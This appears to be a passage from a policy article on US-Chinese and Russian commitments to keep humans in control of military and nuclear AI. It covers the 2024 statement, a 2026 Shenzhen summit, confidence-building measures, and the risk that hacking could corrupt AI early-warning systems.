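Pranay Vaddi, the White House's senior arms control official under Biden, said of the 2024 statement in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", though he counted it as a win that both governments published the same sentence. Checking it would mean learning how each country's armed forces use AI, which he called a well-kept secret. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, stressed there that the aim had never been to keep AI out of nuclear command, since he expects it to be very useful for early warning. A president who ordered a launch because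 hackers had corrupted an AI warning system would therefore still be keeping the promise.

The wording in 2026 was broader but no easier to check. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

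Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that it is more useful to judge the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. By that standard, the dialogue and channel have some value, particularly since the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

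Russia, China and the United States have so far made less progress toward a three-way commitment. A week before their Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that they were discussing a mutual promise to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Putin said afterwards that the summit's declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient", because the three countries, Britain and France have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would reassure rivals about missiles but would not limit hacking.

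In November 2026 Perry World House started a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that China, the United States and other nuclear powers might accept. It doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three nuclear "peers", but thinks concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation. It also observes that governments fairly easily disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, although they have not formally committed to renouncing them. A promise not to hack nuclear command systems would be harder to get, because some governments may want to hack them.

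Washington and Beijing could start with something closer to the 1971 agreement, using the new incident channel to report signs of interference with their warning systems. Neither government would have to admit what its own hackers can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
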